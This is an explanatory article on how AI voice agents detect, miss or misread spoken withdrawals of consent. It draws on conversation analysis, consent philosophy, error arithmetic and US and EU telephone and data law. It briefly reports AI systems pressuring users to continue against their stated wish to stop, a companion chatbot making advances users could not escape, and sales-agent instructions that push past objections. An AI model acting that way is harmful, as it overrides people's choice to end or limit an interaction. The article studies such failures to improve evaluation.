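# Detecting when a person withdraws consent in a live spoken conversation with an AI

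## What it means to withdraw consent by voice

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation, by telephone or through a device such as a smart speaker. Companies use voice agents to sell things, run surveys and answer customers' questions. People sometimes want to leave the conversation, or opt out of part of it, and say so in ordinary speech. Detecting a withdrawal of consent means recognising such a remark during the conversation and doing what the person asked.

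In a hypothetical call, a voice agent phones a man at home for a customer survey, and he agrees to answer a few questions. After two questions, the agent asks how likely he is, from zero to ten, to recommend the company to a friend. He says, "I'm actually about to eat." The agent thanks him and goes on to the next question.

The man never said "no" or "stop", but a human caller would probably have offered to ring back. Maynard, Freese and Schaeffer (2010), who studied recorded calls inviting people to take part in a long-running Wisconsin survey, note that people who turn down a request often give an explanation instead of an explicit refusal.

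### Consent and taking it back

Consent is permission that makes an otherwise unacceptable action acceptable, but it has limits. *The Scope of Consent*, a short entry on the subject, gives the example of a woman who lets one person into her home. She has not thereby let in anyone else or allowed her visitor to kiss her. Dougherty's (2021) book of the same title defines scope as the range of actions that a person permits by consenting. The man in the call permitted some questions, but that does not establish whether he also permitted a recording.

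A withdrawal is anything a person says that takes back agreement to all or part of an interaction, whether they phrase it as a refusal, a stop request or an excuse. Its scope is what it covers. The term applies a little loosely to unsolicited calls, since someone who answers the phone and says "not interested" had agreed to very little. In a random sample of 1,000 outbound calls by AI agents in commercial use, *FEND* (2026) found that 48.1% reached a live person and most of the rest reached voicemail.

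Philosophers disagree about what consent is, and their answers affect which withdrawals a system can miss. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, sets out the main positions. One holds that consent is a state of mind. Another holds that consent requires successful communication, so there is none until the other party understands it. Dougherty holds that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will, whether or not the other party understands it. These views are about giving consent, but they can also be applied to withdrawing it. The communication view then implies, oddly, that a remark the agent failed to understand is not a withdrawal, so no agent could ever miss one. On the state-of-mind view, a man who longs to hang up but keeps answering politely has withdrawn consent, even though he gives the system nothing to detect. The definition above follows Dougherty's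 approach, so a person who expresses a withdrawal aloud has withdrawn consent even if the agent doesn't understand.

Dougherty adds that the person receiving consent sometimes has a duty to gather more evidence about what it covers, for instance by asking. Woodard objects that this requires people to weigh so much about conventions, context and personality that it gives little guidance in messy cases. A voice agent with a second or so to reply is usually in a messy case, even leaving aside what the law would count as a withdrawal.

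Research on technology design treats the ability to withdraw consent as part of consent itself. One common list requires consent to be voluntary, informed, revertible (able to be withdrawn), specific and unburdensome. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) match each item to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. They also asked eight experts to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent to voice assistants. Voice commands that revoke access to personal data were among the seven highest-rated requirements. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) applies the same list to Replika, a companion chatbot, and finds problems with revertibility because users struggled to disengage or change the subject once the chatbot had begun making advances.

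A system can miss a withdrawal (a false negative), as in the survey call, or wrongly treat another utterance as a withdrawal (a false positive, or false alarm). *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real call in which a respondent asked the AI interviewer for a moment to find a quieter place. The interviewer waited, and the respondent finished the survey. If the interviewer had treated the request as a withdrawal and ended the call, it would have cut off a willing participant.

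People can just hang up. In the same study, 29 of the 70 people who answered the phone hung up during the introduction, in which the interviewer identified itself as an AI and offered to end the survey. Hanging up ends the call without the system having to detect a withdrawal, but it doesn't settle what happens to the recording or whether the person will be called again.

### What a withdrawal can cover

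Five scopes matter for voice agents. The example utterances are invented.

| Scope | Example | What honouring it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop speaking | "Hang on, let me finish." | The agent falls silent and listens |
| Drop the topic | "I'd rather not discuss my health." | The conversation continues without that subject |
| End the call | "I've got to go." | The agent closes politely and disconnects |
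| Stop recording or using data | "I don't want this recorded." | The recording stops, and the company stops using what the request covers |
| Never call again | "Take me off your list." | The company removes the number from everything it dials |

Some scopes in the table include the ones above them, since someone who wants the call to end also wants the agent to stop talking. Recording is separate, because a person may object to it and happily keep chatting, or may end a call without minding that a recording exists.

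Technical work on "stopping" mostly concerns the top row. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on eight conversational actions. One of them, "Stop", requires the model to stop speaking when the user interrupts and stay silent while the user continues. Another, "Recover", requires it to re-enter the conversation after an interruption. None of the eight is ending the call, so a model could do well on both "Stop" and "Recover" and still keep talking to someone who had interrupted in order to leave.

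*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests refusal of a topic, though only in text. A scripted user with suicidal thoughts turns down the chatbot's suggestion to seek help elsewhere. The user refuses again, up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot repeats the suggestion, and then asks to talk about something else. A chatbot may have good reason to persist on that subject. The first scripted refusal is "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." It rejects one suggestion but asks to continue the conversation, so a system that treated "no thanks" as a goodbye would misinterpret it.

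One utterance often fits several rows. Someone who says "I'm actually about to eat" is asking the agent to stop talking and very likely to end the call, but has not ruled out a call tomorrow. "Leave me alone" probably rules out tomorrow as well. "Stop" on its own could mean almost anything in the table, depending on what the agent was doing. People find this hard too. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a text chat service in which human workers wrote the replies. The workers were often unsure whether a user had finished, and the users were sometimes unsure themselves. So the workers kept checking, and one user answered, "Maybe not now.. Why keep asking?"

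### Two ways to build a voice agent

According to *DuplexCascade* (2026), most deployed systems are chains of separate components. A speech detector decides whether the incoming sound is a person talking and when that person has finished. For years, the usual rule was to treat about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn (Lu, Wang and colleagues, *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, 2026). Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, then produces a transcript. A large language model uses the transcript to write a reply, which speech synthesis turns into sound. Leybzon and colleagues built their interviewer this way and name the live transcript as the main input to its decisions. The language model can't recover anything the transcript leaves out. *C3* (2025) gives intonation as an example. A weary "sure" and a cheerful one reach the language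 model as the same text.

The alternative is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o in May 2024 made this design widely known, and Dong and colleagues' tests included recent commercial examples such as GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Such a model can in principle use tone of voice. It can also be full-duplex (able to listen and speak at the same time), as can some chains.

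In practice, the designs overlap. Most single-model systems still use an added speech detector or similar module to decide whose turn it is, according to *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). Lu and colleagues therefore sort systems by whether the decision to yield happens in an outside module, in a small predictor that reads the language model's internal state, or in the model's own output stream. This matters for withdrawals because a detector that uses only sound and timing can silence the agent without detecting whether the man wants a ten-second pause or wants to go and have his dinner.

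### Where a withdrawal gets lost

For a spoken withdrawal to take effect, the system must detect the speech, transcribe it, interpret it as a withdrawal and act on it. A single audio model combines transcription and interpretation in one step.

An agent is most likely to miss what a person says while it is talking. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) notes that most speech models at the time could not listen while generating speech. Systems that can do both still have reasons to ignore some of what they hear. A guide from LiveKit, a company that makes software for building voice agents, advises developers that a "yeah" or "mm-hmm" during a reply should not always interrupt it. These sounds, called backchannels, show that someone is listening without trying to take the turn. The guide also explains how to turn interruptions off while the agent performs an irreversible action, such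 as writing to a database. With interruptions off, a person who says "wait, don't" will not stop the action.

A transcription error could explain the invented call. Suppose the software turned "I'm actually about to eat" into "actually about eight". The agent had just asked for a number from zero to ten, so it stored an eight, thanked the man and moved on. Someone who checked the transcript later would see nothing wrong. Mistakes like this also affect some speakers more than others.

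A perfect transcript does not settle what the person meant. In an encounter recorded in *Everything Counts* (2025), a man says goodbye in French to a talking robot and wishes it a good day. The robot's screen shows his words correctly. The robot then asks, "Do you have to leave?", and he apologises and explains that he has to go. The study interprets the question fairly generously, as a request for the reason he had not given. Even so, he had to tell the robot he was leaving a second time.

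Instructions can also lead an agent to misread what a person says. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) includes an AI cold-caller's instructions to take an active lead, adapt to objections and guide the prospect to "a confirmed next step". An agent following these instructions could easily treat "I'm about to eat" as another objection.

Acting on a withdrawal is a separate step from acknowledging it. A language model can generate "Of course, goodbye", but the line stays open unless the software also issues a command to disconnect. Taking a number off a calling list means changing a record stored elsewhere. Sometimes the necessary command does not exist. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) found that Amazon's Alexa let people approve data sharing by voice mid-conversation but offered no way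 to revoke that approval by voice, however clearly they asked.

An agent may also recognise the request and resist it. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions that uses written conversations, has a category for systems that pressure users to continue "against their stated wish to stop".

### How small losses add up

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system hears 98% of withdrawals, transcribes 95% of those it hears adequately, understands 85% of those it transcribes, and acts on 97% of those it understands. Each rate applies only to what survived the step before, so the share that gets through is the product:

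0.98 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.97 ≈ 0.77

Out of 1,000 withdrawals, the system detects 980, transcribes 931, correctly interprets about 791 and acts on about 768. The four steps succeed nearly 94% of the time on average, but almost a quarter of the people do not get what they asked for. Detecting every withdrawal would raise the overall success rate only to 78%, while improving correct interpretation from 85% to 95% would bring it to 86%.

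The multiplication is valid only if each rate is conditional on the earlier steps. A language model that understands 85% of neatly typed refusals may do worse on the broken transcripts of people talking over a machine, in which case using the 85% figure would overstate the system's performance. No published test seems to follow the same set of real withdrawals through all four points.

The simulated callers in current tests are poorly suited to showing how a person withdraws consent by voice. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), the simulated customer hangs up by calling a function. Its instructions list six occasions for doing so, such as five turns in a row without progress, but a simple change of mind is not among them. The automated caller in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) decides whether to continue mainly from the agent's latest response. It stays on the line if that response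 leaves a question unanswered and ends the call if the agent signs off.

The 77% in the example is the system's recall, the share of real withdrawals that it catches. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 23%. Precision is the share of flagged utterances that really are withdrawals. If the same system flagged 960 utterances, 768 of them correctly, its precision would be 80%. The other 192 would be false alarms, such as a person asking for a moment to find their glasses. Neither figure means much alone, because an agent that hung up at the first sound from the other end would have perfect recall but be useless. Recall is also harder to estimate from real calls, because the system does not flag the withdrawals it misses.

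Both figures also depend on the scope of the request. If the agent in the survey call had gone quiet when the man spoke and then asked its next question, it would have responded correctly if he only wanted it to stop speaking, but not if he wanted to end the call.

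## How people refuse and ask to stop in speech

The man who said "I'm actually about to eat" refused in an ordinary way. Conversation analysts, who closely study recordings of everyday talk, have long compared how people accept and turn down invitations, offers and requests. Acceptances tend to be quick and plain. In one recording a woman says, "Why don't you come up and see me sometime", and her friend starts saying "I would like to" before the invitation is finished.

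Refusals are typically more elaborate than acceptances. Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just Say No?*, reprint a call in which Mark invites Jane to dinner on Saturday. Jane waits four-tenths of a second and says, "Well, it'd be great but we promised Carol already." She refuses without using the word "no", and her answer has the four features that Kitzinger and Frith list as typical: a delay, a preface ("well"), a softening remark ("it'd be great") and a reason.

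When people give a reason for refusing, they usually say that they can't, rather than that they don't want to. This spares everyone's feelings, because a prior engagement is nobody's fault. But a listener who takes the reason literally may try to work around it. If a man says he can't talk because he is about to have dinner, the listener may offer to call back afterward, which the man may not want either.

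Sometimes a refusal sounds like a yes. In another recording, one person asks, "Will you call him tonight for me?" The other says "Yeah", and after a very short pause the first says "Please". The asker evidently heard the "yeah" as reluctance, but it would read as a yes in a voice agent's transcript.

Analysts find refusals like these by looking at what the listener does next. When someone answers the offer of a programming lesson with "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved", the person offering it replies that programming is really interesting. People don't try to change your mind unless they think you are saying no. A voice agent's rebuttal is weaker evidence that it recognized a refusal, since a sales script may produce one after almost any remark. Refusals that the listener missed are much harder to find with this method.

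### How much a pause gives away

Software can easily measure the silence before a reply, but refusals are not reliably late. In *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) timed 123 acceptances and 72 refusals of invitations, offers, requests and suggestions in recorded telephone calls. In both groups, the first word most often came about a quarter of a second after the other person stopped talking. The groups differed clearly only among the slow replies, with 25% of refusals and 9% of acceptances beginning after more than 700 milliseconds.

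A system that flagged every reply that slow would catch 18 of the 72 refusals on these calls and wrongly flag 11 acceptances, for a recall of 25% and a precision of 62%. The opening sounds are more useful. Replies that began with "well" were refusals 78% of the time, compared with 67% for "um" or "uh", 60% for an audible breath, and 21% for replies with none of these. Flagging any reply with at least one of the three would catch about 47 refusals and wrongly flag about 29 acceptances. Recall would rise to 65% and precision would stay at 62%, provided the system keeps a record of the breaths and the "um"s. Precision would be lower in calls where fewer people refuse.

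Kendrick and Torreira also found that delay goes with hedging more than with refusing. Half-hearted acceptances typically started about half a second after the other person finished. Flat refusals were fast, and a third began while the other person was still talking. In one, a woman whose friend has tried to reward her with frozen fruit says, "Oh Les for goodness sake no". So the plainest refusals often come while a voice agent is still speaking and may not be listening.

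A hesitant refusal can include a long pause. In one call, Anne turns down an offer of help by saying "um", pausing for 900 milliseconds and then adding, "no I don't think so". A system that follows the usual rule of ending a turn after 300 milliseconds of silence would take "um" as her whole answer.

Listeners infer more from a pause than they should, given these numbers. Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment by Roberts, Francis and Morgan in which participants heard simulated calls where someone agreed to a request, for example with "Sure!", after a gap of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the gap, the less willing the speaker seemed. A later study replicated the result across languages.

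### Do listeners understand a refusal without "no"?

Kitzinger and Frith argued against rape-prevention courses that taught young women to "just say no". They ran focus groups with 58 female school and university students, many of whom said that a bare "no" felt rude, arrogant or foolish. The women preferred excuses, compliments and postponements such as "not ready yet". One of them, Tara, said she had the same difficulty getting out of conversations, and often talked "for hours and hours" to a man who was keen on her while wishing she were somewhere else.

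From this and the recordings of everyday talk, Kitzinger and Frith conclude that the word "no" is neither sufficient nor necessary for a refusal. Men also turn down dinner invitations with pauses and excuses, and understand when others do it. They therefore argue that a man who says he didn't realise a woman was refusing sex, because she never said "no", is claiming not to understand something he understands elsewhere. The argument is strong for ordinary refusals, but applying it to sexual ones is an inference, because the focus groups recorded women talking about refusing, and Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that used recordings of real sexual refusals.

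The opposing view is that many such cases are honest miscommunication. UC Davis' *Why College Men May Hear 'Yes' When Women Mean 'No'* describes a questionnaire that Michael Motley, a communication researcher, gave to 30 women and 60 men. It listed 16 things a woman might say to resist a sexual advance, each with four possible meanings, only one of which was "stop". The women recalled using each message and chose what they had meant. Half the men recalled hearing it and chose what they thought the woman had meant, and the other half chose what they would mean by saying it. Men understood "Let's stop this" accurately, but they were equally likely to take "Let's be friends" as encouragement or as a request to stop. Few men would have meant "stop" by any of the indirect messages. Motley concludes that men interpret a woman's remark by imagining why they would say it.

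The men and women who answered the questionnaire were remembering different occasions, so their answers cannot show that any particular man misunderstood any particular woman. The questionnaire also left out the pause, the tone and everything that had happened beforehand. In the one item that UC Davis prints in full, three of the four answers begin "You want to go further", so a man who guessed at random would pick "stop" only a quarter of the time.

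Two later studies support Kitzinger and Frith, but neither is conclusive. In *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen held two focus groups with young men, who readily recognised refusals that lacked the word "no", including wordless ones. But a refusal is easier to recognise in a discussion group than when you don't want to hear it. A related paper by the same researchers, *If a girl doesn't say 'no'…*, examines how young men use "not knowing" to excuse rape.

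*The Effectiveness of Affirmative Sexual Consent Cues* (Upadhyay, Lavis and Proeve, 2025) reports an experiment on non-verbal cues with 148 students. Each read one version of a story in which a woman makes advances to a man. He either gives no clear signal, shows reluctance through subtle cues (avoiding eye contact, looking uninterested) or refuses through open ones (pushing her away, shaking his head). The students' average rating of his consent was 35.0 with no clear signal, 26.5 with subtle cues and 26.6 with open ones, so subtle cues lowered perceived consent about as much as open ones. Yet the students ranked the open cues as more effective, and blamed the man more when he had used subtle ones. Listeners may recognise an indirect refusal and still blame the person for being indirect.

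The two sides partly measure different things. Conversation analysts study people who hear the whole exchange, including its timing and tone, and usually have little reason to misunderstand. Motley's respondents judged isolated sentences on paper. A voice agent that works from a transcript has more context than they did, but like them it lacks many of the cues from timing and tone. Good human performance on the telephone therefore doesn't guarantee that such an agent will understand, so its understanding should be tested directly.

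### Turning down a caller

A survey interviewer's call is the closest human parallel to an unwanted call from a voice agent. In *Keeping the Gate*, Maynard and Schaeffer (1997) found that people regularly decline early, just after the caller gives the reason for the call, and that those who decline politely say it is a bad time.

In *An Interactional Model of the Call for Survey Participation*, Schaeffer, Garbarski and colleagues (2013) studied 514 recorded calls made in 2004 to members of the long-running Wisconsin survey, all of whom had left high school in 1957. The researchers paired each of 257 refusals with an acceptance from someone whose background suggested a similar willingness to take part. Of those who refused, 57 did so during the greetings and another 95 while the interviewer was describing the study, so 152 (59%) refused before the interviewer had asked them for anything. A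 system that looked for refusals only in the answers to its own questions would miss most of these refusals.

The questions people asked when called also helped predict whether they would agree to the interview. People who asked something like "Who's calling?" or "What is this about?" before the request had about a third the odds of agreeing that others had. People who asked how long the interview would take had more than five times the odds, probably because many had already decided to take part and were working out when. One of them added, "I'm right in the middle of my meal at the moment". The remark is almost the same as the one in the invented survey call, but here it came with a question that usually preceded a yes.

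People who made small listening sounds ("mm-hm" or "uh-huh") during the introduction had over four times the odds of agreeing, partly because they had to stay on the line to make them. A transcript does not mark where these sounds are missing.

"I'm not interested" was much less ambiguous, and people who said it rarely agreed later in the same call. When one woman said it, the interviewer asked why not. She said, "no reason", and the interviewer told her how important the study was. A man in another call was already in the study, so he came closer than most to withdrawing an agreement rather than declining a new request. He phrased it as uncertainty, saying, "I don't know if I wanna continue in this or not."

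Maynard and colleagues describe how reluctance can build up before a person refuses. One man answers the interviewer's first questions with "Yes" and "No" in a falling tone, and stays silent at several points where people normally make some sound. Asked again whether he remembers the study, he waits 0.9 seconds and says, "Yeah, I remember one." When the request comes, he says he is not going to be interested. Each of these cues is weak, but together they make the refusal fairly predictable.

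Signs of reluctance can also mislead. A woman in the same collection complained that she worked nights and had been getting "messages and crap" about the study, asked how long it would take, and then said, "Well let's just do it." Maynard and colleagues classified the mood before 69 requests as encouraging in 34 cases, discouraging in 10 and ambiguous in 25, even though they had transcripts and could replay the recordings.

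These calls are a limited guide to conversations with voice agents. The people called had known the study for decades, and someone who gets an unexpected call may well be blunter. Most were also refusing to begin, whereas a person who withdraws halfway through a call has already cooperated and may find it more awkward to stop.

### Other languages, and machines

Habits of refusal vary between languages, and people carry them into a second language, which linguists call pragmatic transfer. In *Pragmatic Transfer in ESL Refusals*, Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz (1990) gave a written questionnaire to 40 Japanese people, half answering in Japanese and half in English, and to 20 Americans answering in English. The Japanese respondents who wrote in English often kept the order and content of a Japanese refusal. For instance, their excuses tended to be vaguer than the Americans' about where they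 had to be and when. Because the answers were written, the study covers word choice but not pauses or tone.

A system can miss a refusal because of the speaker's pronunciation or because of their phrasing. A man with a strong accent may say "Stop calling me" as directly as anyone, but the system may have difficulty transcribing it, which better speech recognition would help with. A woman whose English pronunciation the software handles easily may refuse by saying "I have a small matter today". Better speech recognition would not help in her case, because the system can already transcribe every word and still not recognise the refusal.

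People may also refuse a voice agent more bluntly than they would refuse a person, because they have less reason to worry about hurting its feelings. That could make their refusals easier to detect. The evidence so far is only suggestive. Many people hung up on Leybzon and colleagues' AI interviewer, but people hang up on human interviewers too, and the man in *Everything Counts* was polite even to a robot. A fair test would randomly assign calls to human and AI callers using the same script, then compare how people word their refusals.

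### From plain words to silence

The table is ordered roughly from explicit statements to silence. Most of the examples are invented. The last column gives what the person might mean if they are not withdrawing consent. Whether the agent should treat the remark as a withdrawal anyway is a separate question.

| What the person does | Cues | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop calling me." | The words are enough | Talking to someone else in the room |
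| "I'm not interested." | The words, often before any request | Doesn't want this offer but will hear another |
| "No." | The word, perhaps with a falling tone | Answering the question the agent just asked |
| "Well... I don't think so." | "Well", a pause, a hedge | Unsure of a fact |
| "I'm actually about to eat." | A reason why they can't talk | Has a few minutes, if the agent is quick |
| "Maybe another time." | A postponement with no date | Really would like a call another time |
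| "What is this about?" | A question before the agent has explained, perhaps in a sharp tone | Wants to know what the call is about |
| "How long will this take?" | A question, perhaps with a sigh | Planning to take part |
| "Yeah... I guess." | A late, flat or quiet agreement | Agrees, but is tired |
| Says nothing | A long pause, no "mm-hm" | Thinking, or has the phone on mute |
| Hangs up | The line closes | The connection dropped |

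## Which utterances should count as a withdrawal

Suppose two people review the survey call in which the man said, "I'm actually about to eat." One records an error because the man wanted to go and the agent carried on, while the other records none because he never asked it to stop. They agree about what happened on the call but disagree about what a person has to say to withdraw consent.

An evaluator has to decide which utterances count as withdrawals before counting errors. Some excuses count, so the evaluator must also decide which ones. Courts and regulators have made similar distinctions for telephone calls and police interviews, and their rules are a useful starting point, although nobody wrote them for evaluating software.

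### The American telephone rule

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) generally requires callers to get a person's consent before phoning with an automatic dialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, decided in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Fox and Garvin (2024), in *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, explain that the ruling covers outbound calls, whether the software invents a voice or clones a real one. A company whose voice agent phones people therefore usually needs their consent and has to let them revoke it. The ruling does not cover customers who ring an AI helpline or talk to a smart speaker.

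Later that month, the FCC adopted *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers to Stop Robocalls* (2024), which let a person revoke consent using "any reasonable method to clearly express a desire not to receive further calls". The rule concerned future calls, so the man who wanted his dinner had not revoked consent unless he also wanted the company to stop calling. Someone who only wants to end the current call has to hang up or rely on the agent to end it.

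The rule gave more detail about how people could revoke consent than about which words counted. Seven expressions, including "stop", "cancel" and "unsubscribe", always counted when someone texted them in reply to a message. Other wording in a text counted if a reasonable person would understand it as a request to revoke consent. The FCC's list covered only text replies, although the National Consumer Law Center's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments in 2024/2025* describes the seven expressions as things people can say or text. The rule had no similar list for speech, but using an automated voice or keypad opt-out during a call also counted automatically.

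People could also use other methods, such as leaving a voicemail. If the caller disputed the request, the person had to produce evidence of having made it. The caller could then try to show, from the totality of the circumstances, that the person had not conveyed it in a reasonable manner. Those circumstances included whether the person could reasonably expect the request to get through and whether the caller could act on it without undue burden. A company would have trouble arguing that speaking to its voice AI was an unreasonable way to reach it. It could more plausibly argue that the person had not been clear, and the 2024 rule gives little guidance on what counts as clear in speech.

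### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FCC's interpretations of the TCPA now carry less weight in court. Seven federal appeals courts had held that trial judges must accept them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025). The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a 2025 case about unwanted faxes. Judges must interpret the statute themselves, "affording appropriate respect to the agency's interpretation" (quoted in National Law Review's *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders*, 2025). A judge may still agree with the FCC that an AI voice is an artificial voice, but a company being sued can now argue otherwise.

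The FCC then changed the revocation rule itself in an order released on October 1, 2026, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. From November 25, a caller may choose one or more exclusive ways for people to revoke consent: an automated voice or keypad opt-out, standard words in a text reply, or a website or telephone number. The caller must disclose the choice clearly on the call or in the text, and can then ignore requests made any other way. Callers that choose no exclusive method must still accept requests made "in any reasonable manner".

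In 2024 the FCC rejected exclusive methods as potentially "a significant obstacle" for people who want the calls to stop. The FCC's draft of the new order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), gives the case for allowing them. Businesses complained about the cost of recognising non-standard requests, and one commenter claimed that some people used "ambiguous phrases designed to evade recognition" so that they could sue. Consumer groups including NCLC (2026) also wanted easy, automated opt-outs, partly so that people would not cut off fraud alerts by accident.

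Suppose a voice agent reminds a woman of a dental appointment and tells her to use a website if she wants no more calls. She says, "Please don't ring me again." Her meaning is obvious, but under the new rule the company may be free to ignore her request. If the company chooses an automated voice opt-out instead of a website, the outcome is less clear, because the agent itself might count as that opt-out. Sales calls also come under a separate rule, which the draft did not change, that requires companies to record do-not-call requests.

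An evaluator should therefore not use legal effect to judge whether a system missed a withdrawal. Otherwise the company could improve its score by changing the announcement at the start of the call, without the agent understanding anyone better.

### A request with hours attached

Emily Schweitzer gave Comenity Bank her mobile number when she applied for a credit card. She later fell behind on her payments, and the bank began making automated calls to her. In October 2014 she told an employee that she couldn't afford to pay. insideARM, a debt-collection news site, reprints what she said next. She began, "if you guys cannot call me, like, in the morning", and also mentioned her working hours, explaining that she couldn't discuss her debts at work. She added that her phone was "ringing off the hook".

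The calls went on for another five months. They stopped after Schweitzer told a different employee, "Just please stop calling me", according to Manatt's *Eleventh Circuit's Decision on Partial Revocation Stands*. She sued over the calls made during those five months.

Schweitzer's October request resembles the polite refusals that conversation analysts describe. She gives a reason, says "can't" rather than "won't", and starts a sentence with "if" but never reaches the main clause. The trial judge ruled for the bank without a trial. According to Midpage's *Emily Schweitzer v. Comenity Bank*, the judge's grounds were that the bank had no reason to know she wanted no further calls and that her wording about the hours was too indefinite.

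In *Emily Schweitzer v. Comenity Bank* (2017), the bank argued on appeal that the only effective revocation is an unequivocal request for no further communication whatsoever. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this and held that people can partially revoke consent under the TCPA. It found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Schweitzer had withdrawn consent to the morning calls, but left that decision to the jury.

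The bank's rule does not separate how clear a request is from how much it covers. "Don't call me before six" is clear, but it covers only part of the day. A labelling guide should require annotators, the people who label the recordings, to record whether the person withdrew any consent and, if so, what the withdrawal covers. They may have to leave part of the scope open. For example, Schweitzer did not say when her work day ended, so an annotator should not invent a time.

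The new FCC rule also allows partial revocation, but by kind of message rather than by time of day. If a person asks a company to stop sending payment reminders, the company may still send fraud alerts. A request to stop made in response to a sales call covers all future automated sales calls from that company.

### "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer"

American criminal law has a stricter test. Robert Davis agreed to talk without a lawyer when Navy investigators questioned him about the killing of another sailor. About an hour and a half into the interview, he said, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The investigators asked whether he was requesting one, and he said no. They continued for about another hour, until he asked for a lawyer more plainly.

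In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld Davis's conviction. It held that officers must stop questioning a suspect if he speaks clearly enough that a reasonable officer would understand the remark as a request for a lawyer. This sounds much like the FCC's 2024 test for text messages. It is strict because questioning can continue if the officer would think only that the suspect *might* want a lawyer. The majority called it good practice to ask what the suspect meant but did not require officers to ask, as four justices would have done.

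Janet Ainsworth, a law professor, had criticised demands for clarity a year earlier in *In a Different Register* (1993). She argued that people with little power in a conversation, and women in particular, often hedge or phrase a request as a question, so a rule that demands directness best protects assertive speakers. She wanted the police to stop questioning a suspect at any mention of a lawyer. The majority in *Davis* accepted that its rule might disadvantage suspects who were frightened or had limited language skills, but worried about obstructing investigations.

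A hedge can also express real indecision. When asked, Davis said he did not want a lawyer, so Ainsworth's rule would have ended an interview he was apparently willing to continue. But a needless stop does much less harm in a customer survey than in a murder investigation. The company loses a few answers, and can usually get them later if the person was willing after all. So I expect a good rule for voice agents to give hedged requests more weight than the *Davis* rule does.

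Ainsworth's objection applies especially to evaluation, because a strict rule can hide the unfairness it causes. Suppose two groups of 100 people all want to end a call. In the first group, 80 say so directly and 20 hedge. In the second, 40 say so directly and 60 hedge. Suppose also that a system catches 95% of direct requests and 30% of hedged ones. If only direct requests count as withdrawals, the people who hedged are left out of the calculation, and recall is 95% for both groups. If hedged requests also count, recall is 82% for the first group and 56% for the second.

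### As easy to take back as to give

Article 7(3) of the EU's GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The article covers personal data, such as a recording of the call, rather than the conversation itself. It also deals more with how much effort withdrawing takes than with how clearly a person must say it, so it does not settle whether a hedged statement should count as a withdrawal.

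A useful check on a labelling guide is whether it accepts withdrawals as casual as the permission it accepts. If it counts "yeah, go on then" as permission to record a call, it should also count "actually, maybe don't record this" as taking that permission back. The GDPR requires consent to be unambiguous, so arguably the offhand "yeah" should never have counted. That is a reason for the agent to ask for a clearer yes at the start, but it doesn't justify demanding a clearer no later.

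Under the new American rule, a person might agree to future calls in a few spoken words and then have to find a website to stop them, which would be hard to defend under Article 7(3). Seymour and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Alexa.

### Three standards for the same five remarks

These rules suggest three standards a labelling guide could use. Under a strict standard, a remark counts as a withdrawal only if the person directly asks for something to stop. Under an ordinary-listener standard, it counts if a typical person who had heard the call so far would think the speaker was probably withdrawing consent. Under a precautionary standard, it counts if that listener would see withdrawal as a realistic possibility, even if another interpretation seemed more likely.

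The table applies them to five remarks. The third is Schweitzer's, the fourth comes from a man in the Wisconsin survey calls, and the others are invented. Each "yes" also gives the scope.

| Remark | Strict | Ordinary listener | Precautionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop calling me." | Yes: future calls | Yes: future calls | Yes: future calls |
| "I'm actually about to eat." | No | Yes: this call | Yes: this call |
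| "If you guys cannot call me, like, in the morning..." | No | Yes: calls at the times she named | Yes: all calls until she confirms the times |
| "I don't know if I wanna continue in this or not." | No | No: undecided | Yes: the interview |
| "How long will this take?" | No | No | No |

The last remark doesn't count as a withdrawal even under the precautionary standard, because people in the Wisconsin calls who asked about length were much more likely than others to take part. If a labeling guide counted every such question as a withdrawal, a system trained on those labels would learn to hang up on willing people. The label could reasonably change if the person had already said twice that they were busy.

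Suppose an agent treats "Stop calling me" and "I'm actually about to eat" as withdrawals and ignores the other three remarks. Under the strict labels, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 50%, because the remark about eating is a false alarm. Under the ordinary-listener labels, its recall is 67% and its precision is 100%. Under the precautionary labels, its precision is still 100%, but its recall falls to 50%. Customers can learn very little from any of these figures if the company doesn't also report which labelling standard it used.

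The ordinary-listener standard is the best choice for the main label because it counts the indirect refusals people use every day without requiring annotators to treat every doubt as a no. The precautionary standard confuses what the person probably meant with how careful the agent should be when it isn't sure. The right amount of care depends on what the agent does next, since asking "Shall I let you go?" is much less disruptive than disconnecting. The strict standard is still useful as a minimum test, because a system that misses "Stop calling me" has a serious problem however it handles hints.

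### When annotators disagree

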